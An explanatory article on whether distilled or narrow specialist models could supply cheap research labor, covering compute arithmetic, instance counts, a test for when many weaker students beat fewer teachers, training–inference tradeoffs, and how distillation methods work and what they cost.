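# Distilled and specialist small models as a cheap source of research labor

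## What counts as research labor when the researcher is a model

Research labor is the work of finding, testing and judging new results. Until recently people did nearly all of it, so a laboratory that wanted more had to hire. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text and computer code, now do some of this work. Unlike a scientist, a trained model can be copied, and its developer can run as many copies as the available hardware allows. Each running copy, working on its own task, is called an instance.

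Large models use a lot of hardware, so a developer may use a smaller model to run more instances on the same machines. The developer can make one by distillation, which trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher), or can train a narrow model for a single scientific field. How much research labor either yields depends on how many instances the hardware can run and how much research each can do. The number of instances is mostly a matter of arithmetic, but the research ability of each is much harder to measure, partly because it has several components.

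### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model's size is the number of its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (an English word averages about 1.4 tokens). It writes one token at a time, rereading all the text so far before producing the next.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rules of thumb for what this costs. They count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Nearly all the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training costs more per token, because after this forward pass the computer must also work out how to change the parameters. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*,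 a chapter of an online textbook, derives the extra cost. For every matrix, the backward pass calculates how the error depends on the matrix's parameters, and also how it depends on the matrix's inputs, which the layer below needs for its own calculation. Each of these costs as much as the forward pass. That makes 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP per parameter for every token of training text:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
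- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token generated

The same accounting appears in recent technical papers such as *CWM* (2025), on a model for writing code, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025).

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, FLOP. Generating a token takes 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP, so the training run uses as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens, three times the number the model trained on. This ratio is the same for a model of any size because the parameter count cancels out. The developer pays for training once. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, notes that developers commonly train the most capable models on tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do this arithmetic), while running each instance takes only a few dozen.

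The rules of thumb for compute need two corrections for small models. First, many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters, so their compute per token depends on the active parameters. Second, the rules leave out attention, the operation by which a model looks back over earlier text, and its compute per token grows with the length of that text. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of attention compute to all other compute as T/8D, where T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent one token). At a width of about 8,000, attention takes as much compute as everything else when the text reaches around 64,000 tokens. For a smaller model of width 4,608, that point is somewhere above 30,000. An agent that works on a problem for days accumulates a lot of text, so a student with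 a tenth of the teacher's parameters may well need more than a tenth of the compute.

### Counting instances

Dividing a stock of inference compute by the compute that one instance uses gives the number of instances:

instances = FLOP available per day ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per instance per day)

In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough chips for running models to equal about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, which could supply roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day after allowing for partly idle chips. They put GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, at 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which implies 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token and 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on the number of ChatGPT messages, came to about 20 trillion tokens a day.

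Converting tokens into workers is the shakier step. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, a human workday is about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could have run about 80 million workers. But on software tasks for which the evaluation group METR had human completion times, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for each hour a person would have needed. At that rate a workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which reduces the count to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Denain and his co-authors estimated 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, and the interval is so wide that the absolute number is nearly useless for planning.

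Comparisons between models are more reliable, because most of the uncertain terms cancel. Suppose a developer sets aside one percent of that compute, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a day, for research. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token. If an instance uses 2.5 million tokens in a working day, it needs 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and the developer can run 100,000 instances. The same compute could run a million instances of a model a tenth the size, or 10,000 of a model ten times the size. The cost ratio, r, is the number of student instances that fit on the compute of one teacher instance. With the 200-billion-parameter model as teacher and the smaller model as student, r is 10, provided that the student does a day's work in the same number of tokens. The ratio is lower if the student writes more, or fails and starts again more often.

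Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling a model's parameters cut its loss, the error in predicting the next token, by about 5 percent when training data was plentiful. A developer with a fixed amount of hardware therefore has to choose between running a few large, better instances and many small, worse ones. But the developer can't tell from the loss how much worse the small ones will be at a given task. A 5 percent change in loss might not affect whether an instance can fix a broken script, but it might greatly affect whether the instance can tell a good idea from a bad one.

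### The parts of research ability

Research labor can be divided into five abilities. Background knowledge is knowing a field's findings and methods. Reasoning is getting from premises to a correct conclusion over several steps. Carrying out long tasks with tools means writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, over hours or days. Choosing what to work on includes picking the question and dropping unpromising lines of work. Judging results is telling whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the claim is worth making.

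In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running inside a program that let it search the web, run code and rent GPUs. It had six days, \$3,000 of model usage and separate credits for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers were then asked to grade the agent's work on each question as they would a conference submission.

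One of the two questions was how to build a distribution-shift detector for tabular foundation models, which make predictions from tables of data. A model's predictions can go wrong when new data no longer resemble the examples it relies on, and the detector would warn when this happens.

The agent reviewed the literature and proposed six candidate approaches. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who had worked on the same question for the original paper, was impressed with the review and found the candidates similar to his team's early ideas. The agent had enough background knowledge and engineering skill to start a real project. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, it found and fixed the fault, then ran its experiments without help.

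The model discarded all six approaches within the first fourteen hours, based on tests on data it had artificially altered. Although more than a hundred hours remained, it never tried a new approach and instead began writing a paper to show that no such detector could exist. Nguyen objected to the logic as much as to the plan. He called the inference a kind of "proof by example", because the failure of a few signals is not evidence that every signal fails.

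The agent's judgment was more mixed than the outcome suggests. When a repeat of the experiment on a second tabular model seemed to reverse the finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It also had access to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft. The reviewer returned "Weak Reject" in ten successive rounds and made much the same objection as Nguyen, that a null result over six hand-designed statistics does not establish the general claim. The agent responded by adding caveats and stopped with 59 percent of its model budget unspent. Nguyen gave the paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. The other paper, on a different question, got 2.

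In two earlier trial runs with the model's extended reasoning switched off, the agent skimmed the literature and wrote much worse prose, but it made the same mistakes in directing the research. Extended reasoning evidently improved some abilities but not others. In a rerun of the detector task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found better data, a dataset with a real-world shift, but it spent its \$3,000 in just over two days and again made no original contribution.

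This evidence is thin in some respects. It covers only two questions and five runs, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and the agents had to submit a paper whatever happened, which may have pushed them toward a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that several members of the team had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they plan to repeat the exercise with newer models. Still, the agents got the engineering to work in every final run but never chose a direction that worked, and reviewer bias is unlikely to explain why an agent would stop with most of its budget left.

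For small models, the retained share, q (the research output of one student instance divided by that of one teacher instance), therefore has to be defined for a specific task. A student might keep nearly all of its teacher's ability to repair a crashed machine but very little of its ability to weigh a result. If the teacher cannot choose a research direction, a student is unlikely to learn how from its outputs.

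### What models do in research now

AI companies give their models a good deal of research work, mostly tasks that people have defined. In its post *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

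The most quoted figure in the post is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the humans'. The figure counts running time, so an hour an agent spends on an approach that fails counts as much as any other. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly describes it as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace.

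Other figures in the post measure the five abilities more directly. OpenAI sorted its agents' output with a scheme from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. That category has since grown, as have technical help and the monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. Success rates rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

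OpenAI is reporting on itself here, and an AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded. The company also acknowledges that it is unclear how counts of code and experiments relate to research progress, and that the compute available to its researchers grew over the same period. Still, the pattern agrees with the detector experiment, which came from a team with no reason to overstate the agents' abilities. Current models can do much of the work of building and running research projects if a person sets the direction and checks the results.

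### A small generalist or a narrow specialist

A distilled generalist is meant to provide the same kind of worker for less money. The student is still a language model that can read papers, write code and use tools, and the hope is that it keeps enough of each ability to be worth running in large numbers. It will tend to differ from its teacher in degree, knowing less, losing track of a task sooner and making more mistakes.

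Developers train or tune a specialist model for one scientific domain or task, and outside that it is weak or useless. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that the innovations behind large language models have also produced better models in fields such as biology and robotics. Many of these do not work with language at all. The tabular models in the detector experiment, for example, predict a missing column in a table but cannot help with a literature review or a research plan. Such a model can do one step of a project at very low cost, but a person or a general model still has to pose the question and judge the value of the answer.

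## The argument that distillation escapes the choice between few large and many small

A developer with fixed hardware has to choose between a few large instances and many small, worse ones. Distillation might loosen the link between size and ability. A small model that learns from a large one's outputs may keep more ability than its size would suggest, and if it keeps enough, the developer gets the numbers along with most of the quality. The argument that this escapes the choice has five premises:

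1. The developer pays for the teacher once, however many instances run afterwards.
2. A student costs r times less to run, so r students fit on the compute of one teacher instance.
3. Each student keeps a share q of the teacher's research output.
4. More workers make up for weaker ones.
5. Research can absorb the extra workers, without most of them repeating each other's work or waiting for the same machines.

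The easiest of these claims to accept is that the developer has to train the teacher only once. Training the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A developer that sets aside 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a day for research uses that much running instances every 60 days, and about six times as much in a year. Distillation takes additional compute, because the teacher has to generate outputs and the student has to train on them, but this is also needed only once.

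The cost ratio r is also fairly easy to estimate, though list prices can mislead. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Moonshot charged \$4 per million output tokens, and OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much. Kimi K2.6 scored 8 points lower on Epoch's index of general capability, close to the score of GPT-5 from the previous August. But Epoch guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs less than four times as much to run. Epoch did not present the two models as teacher and student, but any estimate of r based on prices needs the same correction for margins.

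### Numbers in place of intelligence

The premise that more workers make up for weaker ones is much less certain. Its best-known statement is *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, a 2023 blog post that Lukas Finnveden wrote while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It starts from the Chinchilla rule, from a 2022 study of scaling by Hoffmann and colleagues, under which a model should train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. A model with ten times the parameters then needs ten times the text, and each token takes ten times the compute to process, so training compute grows a hundredfold. The compute for generating one token grows only tenfold. So the larger the model, the more tokens per second it can generate on its own training hardware once training is over.

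Finnveden used this to estimate how much AI labor the world could run. He put the world's stock of GPUs and similar chips at 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second and assumed that a quarter of it would spend a year training one model. If the chips are idle half the time, the model would have about 11 trillion parameters. The same chips could then generate about 23 million tokens per second, or roughly 500,000 streams at 50 tokens per second. He meant this as a rough lower bound.

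Finnveden compared a token of AI output with a second of a human researcher's thinking. If the two were equally valuable, 23 million tokens per second would far exceed the output of all human AI researchers. So AI must overtake humans in total research output earlier, while a token is still worth considerably less than a second of human thought. Until tokens are that valuable, AI's overall intelligence would come from thinking for a very long time, dividing problems into small subtasks, and generating huge numbers of solutions and keeping the best.

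In a footnote he wrote that this assumes one can "make up for lack-of-intelligence by numbers or speed". If that assumption is false, he wrote, humans might dominate AI research until AI systems understand how to do it, and then the systems would dominate by a huge margin. He was also unsure whether tasks divide well enough to occupy 23 million parallel models, and thought AI might instead automate research one task at a time.

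Finnveden was writing about copies of the most capable model available. He mentions distillation only in passing, as one of several ways to run more copies. The argument for distilled researchers applies his assumption to models deliberately made weaker by their developer, so it depends more heavily on that assumption.

His token count is now out of date, but this doesn't hurt the argument. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 40 percent of total AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, could generate between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6. It expects that capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. The comparison with 2023 is uneven because Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token, about 340 times fewer than Finnveden's imagined model. The range is wide because long texts take more compute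 to process. The 20 billion figure is for requests of 8,000 tokens and the 500 million figure is for requests of 128,000, which is closer to what an agent accumulates on a long task.

Readers who returned to the post later questioned its picture of a crowd of mediocre thinkers. One reviewer pointed out that OpenAI's o1 and similar models use extra inference compute to give better answers, not just more answers. Another commenter cited December 2024 results for OpenAI's o3 on a benchmark of visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7 percent in a run that used 33 million tokens and 87.5 percent in one that used 5.7 billion, so using about 170 times as many tokens raised the score by 12 points. Finnveden replied that a long chain of weak steps is still mediocre thinking that adds up to something better. The reviewer granted that a common method, running whole attempts many times and picking the best,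 comes close to what Finnveden had described. The exchange matters for distillation because a developer with spare compute can let fewer teachers think for longer instead of running more students.

### When a population of students wins

The premises about r, q and the absorption of workers combine into a simple test. Take the research output of one teacher instance as 1, and let n instances working together produce n<sup>λ</sup>. The exponent λ is 1 if nothing is lost to crowding and lower if some is. On the same inference compute the developer can run r × n students, each with q times the teacher's output, which together produce q × (r × n)<sup>λ</sup>. Dividing the students' output by the teachers' gives

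q × (r × n)<sup>λ</sup> ÷ n<sup>λ</sup> = q × r<sup>λ</sup>

The number of teachers cancels out. With equal inference compute, the students outperform the teachers when q is greater than 1 ÷ r<sup>λ</sup>.

Suppose that ten students run on the compute of one teacher. If λ is 1, each student has to keep more than a tenth of the teacher's output. If λ is 0.5, ten times the workers produce only about 3.2 times the output, and each student must keep more than 0.32. The share that a student has to keep depends on r and λ as follows:

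| Cost ratio r | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

If adding more researchers in parallel brings sharply diminishing returns, even a very cheap student has to be good. At λ = 0.25, a student that costs a hundredth as much to run as its teacher must still keep about a third of the teacher's output, the same share that a student costing a tenth as much needs at λ = 0.5.

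The test assumes that λ is constant, but the students start from a larger number of workers, where crowding may already be worse. r must account for the students' extra tokens and restarts. The test also assumes that the students' output differs from the teacher's only in quantity.

That last assumption fails when a project includes a step that the student can't do at all. If a project has five necessary steps, and the student performs four as well as its teacher but can never perform the fifth, its average score is 80 percent. A developer who took q as 0.8, with r = 10 and λ = 0.5, would get 2.5 from the test and conclude that students win easily. But the students never finish a project, so their q for the project is zero, and so is q times r<sup>λ</sup>, however large r is. By contrast, a student that performs the step once in a thousand tries will succeed given enough tries, provided that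 a verifier can recognize the success.

The choice of direction, where the agent in the detector experiment failed, is the obvious candidate for such a step. The developer can give that step to a teacher or a person. But then the number of projects depends on how many directions that teacher or person can supply, and adding students doesn't increase it.

### Three meanings of escape

The claim that distillation escapes the choice between few and many can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

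The weakest version of the claim is that a student outperforms a model of the same size trained without a teacher. This makes small models better value, but large ones may still be the better choice for research. If r = 10 and λ = 0.5, and distillation raises a small model's q from 0.15 to 0.25, the test value rises from 0.47 to 0.79, but the teachers are still ahead.

The population sense is the one that matters for research labor, in which the students together must produce more than the teachers would on equal inference compute (q × r<sup>λ</sup> > 1). To support the claim that they do, an experiment must measure both models' research output on the same task and estimate λ for that kind of research.

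In the strongest version of the argument, distillation is lossless, meaning the student does everything the teacher does, so q is 1 on every task. Students are then the better choice whenever they are cheaper and extra workers add anything at all. But matching the teacher on a benchmark is evidence of lossless distillation only for the abilities the benchmark tests.

The research brief *AI* (2026), from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a forecast by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson that bears on how close a cheap model might come to the lossless case. They compared a developer whose training budget stays at \$1,000 with one whose compute investment grows 3.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms help both, but each further increase in compute reduces loss by less. In their calculation, the gap in loss therefore widens at first and later shrinks.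 As it shrinks, a user would need more and more text to tell the two models apart.

The forecast involves no teacher model, so it applies to cheap models in general. It is also about loss, which is a poor guide to ability at any particular research task. Gundlach and his co-authors note that some of the convergence on benchmarks may occur only because tests have a maximum score. They also expect small differences to keep mattering in competitive settings.

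### Output as a product of training and running compute

The test for a winning population covers only the compute that runs the instances. Before training starts, though, a developer has to divide its compute between making a model and running it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, an article for Epoch AI, give a formula for output that covers both. Call the training compute T, the inference compute I and the output f(T, I). They make two assumptions:

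- For a given model, doubling the inference compute doubles the output, because the developer can run twice as many copies.
- The developer can divide training compute by any factor x and keep output the same by multiplying inference compute by x<sup>c</sup>.

The number c measures how much inference compute a given increase in training compute can replace. A tenfold increase in training compute cuts inference compute tenfold if c is 1 and a hundredfold if c is 2.

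The formula follows in two steps. Since x can be anything, set it equal to T. Training compute then falls to 1 and inference compute rises to I × T<sup>c</sup>, with the same output, so f(T, I) = f(1, I × T<sup>c</sup>). By the first assumption, output is proportional to inference compute, which gives

output ∝ I × T<sup>c</sup>

The variable I is the number of workers, and T<sup>c</sup> is how much each unit of inference compute achieves. Erdil and Besiroglu take c to be around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

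The formula implies increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling all the inputs more than doubles the output. If a developer uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for training and the same for inference, doubling only the inference compute doubles output. Doubling both quadruples it when c = 1, because there are twice as many copies and each is twice as productive. A human workforce also gains from better technology, but a highly trained scientist can't be copied.

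Crowding weakens this conclusion. If output grows as the number of workers to the power λ, the assumption that twice the copies produce twice the output sets λ at 1. When λ is lower and the developer can still trade training compute for inference compute as before, the formula becomes (I × T<sup>c</sup>)<sup>λ</sup>, and doubling all compute multiplies output by 2<sup>λ(1 + c)</sup>. With c = 1, doubling compute exactly doubles output at λ = 0.5 and less than doubles it at any lower λ.

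Epoch AI also notes that training and inference compute can usually be traded for each other over only a few orders of magnitude. It shows that increasing returns can survive this limit if the tradeoff holds while the ratio of training to inference compute stays within some fixed bounds, because the developer can scale up both together.

They also expect the returns to end eventually. If N chips produced tokens in proportion to N<sup>a</sup>, with a above 1, then for large enough N each token would take less than one arithmetic operation, which is impossible. For each task, there must be a level of training compute beyond which more doesn't improve the model's performance on it. A larger model adds nothing if a small one already formats references perfectly, but for choosing research questions that level may be far away.

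### The best split of a fixed total

With a fixed total C to divide, so that T + I = C, the developer wants the split that makes I × T<sup>c</sup> as large as possible. At the best split, moving one FLOP from inference to training gains as much as it loses. The proportional gain from one more FLOP of training is c ÷ T, and the proportional loss from one less FLOP of inference is 1 ÷ I. Setting these equal gives T = c × I, so

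training share = c ÷ (1 + c)

With c = 1, half of the compute goes to training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reaches the same result by finding the split that achieves a given performance with the least compute. In its example, a laboratory uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If c = 1, the laboratory can use 10 units for each instead and serve its users equally well with 20 units rather than 101.

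The answer is not very sensitive to c. Values between 0.5 and 2 put the training share between one third and two thirds. A developer who splits evenly when c is really 2 loses about 16 percent of the possible output. For one use of compute to exceed the other by a factor of ten, c would have to be below 0.1 or above 10. The value of c has to hold only near the split the developer chooses. However, inference might still dominate for a developer that has used up every known way of saving inference compute, because extra training no longer reduces the compute needed to run the model.

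### How far developers could trade one for the other

The estimate that c is near 1 rests largely on *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, July 2023), published when GPT-4 was among the newest models. The paper measured how far different techniques let a developer trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, at constant performance. The table gives the largest span for each technique, converted from orders of magnitude to factors. The last column gives the average c that each technique implies, which is the inference span divided by the training span, both in orders of magnitude.

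| Technique | Evidence | Span in training compute | Span in inference compute | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | Language models | 16× | 5× | 0.6 |
| Tree search | Board game Hex | 40× | 40× | 1 |
| Pruning | Image models | about 10× | about 10× | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | Computer code | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 2 |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | Computer code | 10× | 28× | 1.5 |
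| Chain of thought | No estimate | – | – | – |

Overtraining trains a small model on much more text than would be efficient if only training compute counted, and pruning removes a trained model's least important parameters and retrains the rest. Both use extra training compute so that the model takes less compute to run. Tree search, repeated sampling and chain of thought instead use extra compute when the model runs, which reduces the training compute needed. In tree search, a game-playing program examines many possible continuations before each move. Repeated sampling generates many answers and selects among them. A chain of thought writes out intermediate steps, and Villalobos and Atkinson could not measure the span of this trade-off because developers mostly either use the technique or don't.

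So a c of 1 is a round figure for values between about 0.6 and 2. The lower values come mostly from techniques for reducing the compute needed to run a model, which is also the purpose of distillation. As a rule of thumb for most tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that cutting inference compute tenfold would take 10 to 100 times as much training compute, which puts c between 0.5 and 1.

They had low confidence in the largest figure, the factor of a million for code that takes little compute to check. It extends a fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and on an easier set of mathematics problems extra samples eventually stopped helping. They also warned against adding the spans together. In Hex the gains from overtraining and tree search did roughly add up, but overtraining and pruning both work by reducing the number of parameters and probably can't be combined. They did not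 study distillation, but it also shrinks the model, so it may overlap with both.

Later evidence is more mixed. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used 106 models to optimize model size, amount of training text and number of samples together, and found that the best choice was a small, heavily overtrained model that makes many attempts. The models had at most 901 million parameters, and the eight tasks were simple enough for models of that size, so the finding comes from tasks much simpler than research.

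*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) gives a reason why treating c as constant may be wrong. In its simplified mathematical model, a developer splits a fixed budget between training examples and repeated attempts, and further training changes how quickly extra attempts reduce the error. As long as training is still making attempts more effective, the best split gives training a larger share than a calculation that assumes a constant rate would.

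### Distillation as a move along the tradeoff

Epoch AI's article lists distillation, alongside overtraining, as a technique that uses more training compute to save inference compute at constant performance. On this account, a developer that distills is moving to a different point on an existing curve, and whether that helps depends on the starting point. With c = 1, a developer that already splits its compute evenly gains nothing, because doubling training and halving inference would keep output the same but raise total compute from 2 units to 2.5. A developer that uses a hundred times as much compute for inference as for training gains a great deal, as in the laboratory example. A developer that plans to run a huge population of researchers may well be in that position.

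The tradeoff also shows how good distillation would have to be to do better than this. Suppose λ is 1, r is 10 and each student keeps 0.3 of its teacher's output. On the same inference compute, the students produce 10 × 0.3 = 3 times what the teachers would. By the formula, with c = 1, the developer could get the same gain by tripling its training compute, which means adding two more teachers' worth. If making the student takes exactly that much compute, distillation is just another way of moving along the curve. If it takes less, distillation is a real gain, equivalent to raising the whole curve by a constant factor. With c = 0.6, the threefold gain would otherwise take about six times the training compute, so making the student could use more compute and distillation would still be a gain.

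Even such a gain would leave the developer to choose between few large and many small instances, now among students of different sizes. The training share stays at c ÷ (1 + c), because a constant factor drops out of the calculation of the best split. Students that are ten times cheaper than the teacher and keep half of its output would together produce 1.6 times what the teachers would if λ is 0.5, and 5 times if λ is 1. Students that are forty times cheaper and keep a fifth would produce 1.3 times as much at λ = 0.5 and 8 times at λ = 1. The larger student is the better choice when research crowds easily, and the smaller one when it doesn't.

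## How distillation works and what it costs

The compute needed to make a student model depends on the method. Training a small model from scratch under a teacher's guidance can take a thousand times as much compute as tuning an existing small model. Some methods need the probabilities that the teacher calculates internally, while others need only the text it writes, which any paying customer can get.

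### Matching the teacher's probabilities

To choose the next token, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary training looks at the token that actually comes next in the text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In a 2015 paper, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean replaced that single correct token with the teacher's whole set of probabilities. If the teacher gives token a the probability t(a) and the student gives it s(a), the student's loss at that point in the text is

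loss = −Σ t(a) × log s(a)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, split this loss into a constant that depends only on the teacher and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training can only reduce the divergence, which reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

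Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the text so far is "The enzyme breaks down", and the next word happens to be "fat".

| Token | Teacher | Student | Push from ordinary training | Push from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| protein | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| sugar | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| fat | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.8 | −0.1 |

With natural logarithms, the distillation loss is 0.887, of which 0.802 is the constant and 0.085 is the divergence. A training step changes each token's score in proportion to the push, which is the target probability minus the student's. Ordinary training pushes the student hard toward "fat" because one sentence used that word. Over many sentences such pushes average out to sensible probabilities, but a distilled student gets the averages directly, as long as the teacher has them right. *Distillation Scaling Laws* lists several other explanations of why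 distillation works and notes that researchers have not settled on one.

Developers often soften the probabilities with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 2 would turn the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Another common adjustment is to mix the distillation loss with the ordinary one, so that the student learns from both the teacher and the text itself.

This method needs the teacher's full probabilities at every position, so the developer must own the teacher or use a model whose parameters are public. In the basic version, the two models must also share a vocabulary, although *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) works on pairs that divide text into tokens differently. The method in *OPRD* (2026) needs even more access because it also matches the teacher's hidden states, the intermediate numbers inside the network.

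### Training on what the teacher writes

A developer without access to those probabilities can have the teacher write answers and train the student on them as if they were ordinary text. Kim and Rush introduced this method, sequence-level distillation, in 2016. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from October 2025, notes that on average it has the same objective as training on the probabilities. If the teacher completed the enzyme sentence a thousand times, about 700 completions would say "protein", and a student trained on all of them would end up giving "protein" a probability near 0.7. The signal is noisier because each completion shows only one choice.

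For reasoning tasks, the teacher's text includes its intermediate steps as well as the answer, so the developer must be able to see those steps. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 prompts with reasoning written by a 32-billion-parameter model. The student scored 60 percent on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Later gains took much more data than early ones, and the company estimated that reaching 70 percent this way would take about 2 million prompts, five times as many.

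The main weakness of this method is that the teacher's text shows only the situations the teacher gets into. A student that makes a mistake the teacher never makes ends up in a situation its training did not cover, where it may make more mistakes. Song and Zheng cite a result from robotics and control that the worst-case harm from such errors grows with the square of the task's length. If a student goes wrong at one step in 100,000 and every later step is then wasted, it wastes about 5 steps on average in a 1,000-step task and nearly 500 in a 10,000-step task. Research tasks are long, so this matters more for them than for answering questions.

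### Whole trajectories with tools

To train a student to do research work, a developer can record complete trajectories, in which the teacher runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. The student then trains on the text of the teacher's reasoning and commands, usually with the results as context. Recording the trajectories requires an environment, which is a computer with the right files and software.

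Unfamiliar situations are a bigger problem here because the student's actions change what it sees. A student could learn from a recording how the agent in the detector experiment repaired its crashing machines. But if the student's first command produced a different error message, the recording would not show what to do next. Song and Zheng add that the result of an action may appear only many steps later, so the training method also has to work out which earlier decision led to it. They also note that replaying the teacher's history and letting the student take only the next step does not solve the problem, because the earlier steps are still the teacher's.

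### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation reverses the roles, so that the student writes and the teacher grades. Thinking Machines Lab describes the method as a loop:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token gets a score, log t(a) − log s(a).
4. A training step makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

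In the enzyme example, a student that writes "protein" gets +0.34 for that token, while "sugar" gets −0.41 and "fat" gets −0.69. The teacher scores every token, including those that follow the student's mistakes. In one of the company's examples, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave the lowest scores to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning and did not penalize the final answer, which followed predictably from what the student had already written.

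This loop minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which penalizes a student for generating text that is improbable under the teacher. The original method minimizes the forward divergence, which penalizes a student for giving low probability to text that is likely under the teacher. If a student is too small to match all the different outputs its teacher might produce, it will tend to spread its probability across them with the forward divergence and concentrate it on one of them with the reverse.

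The method also gives the student almost no direct push toward tokens that the teacher prefers but the student almost never writes. Developers therefore often tune the student on the teacher's text first. Another option is to have the teacher grade several of the student's most probable tokens at each position, which *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a way to approximate grading the whole vocabulary with less computation. A low score also does not show whether the student made an error or merely chose a different style, a problem that *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyzes.

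The teacher has to supply probabilities for text from another source, but it does not have to generate any text itself. Ordinary chat services do not provide these probabilities.

| Method | Who writes the training text | What the developer needs from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Usually people | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position |
| Answers and reasoning traces | The teacher | Its text, including any reasoning |
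| Tool-using trajectories | The teacher, with replies from tools | Its text and commands, recorded in a working environment |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Its probability for each token the student wrote |

Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to raise the student's score from 60 to 70 percent in about 150 steps. It put the added compute at 1.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP for the student and teacher together. Tuning on more of the teacher's text would have taken an estimated 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP for the student alone, or 4.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> including the teacher's compute to generate the text. By these estimates, on-policy distillation used 9 to 30 times less compute, although the comparison depends on the company's extrapolation to 2 million prompts.

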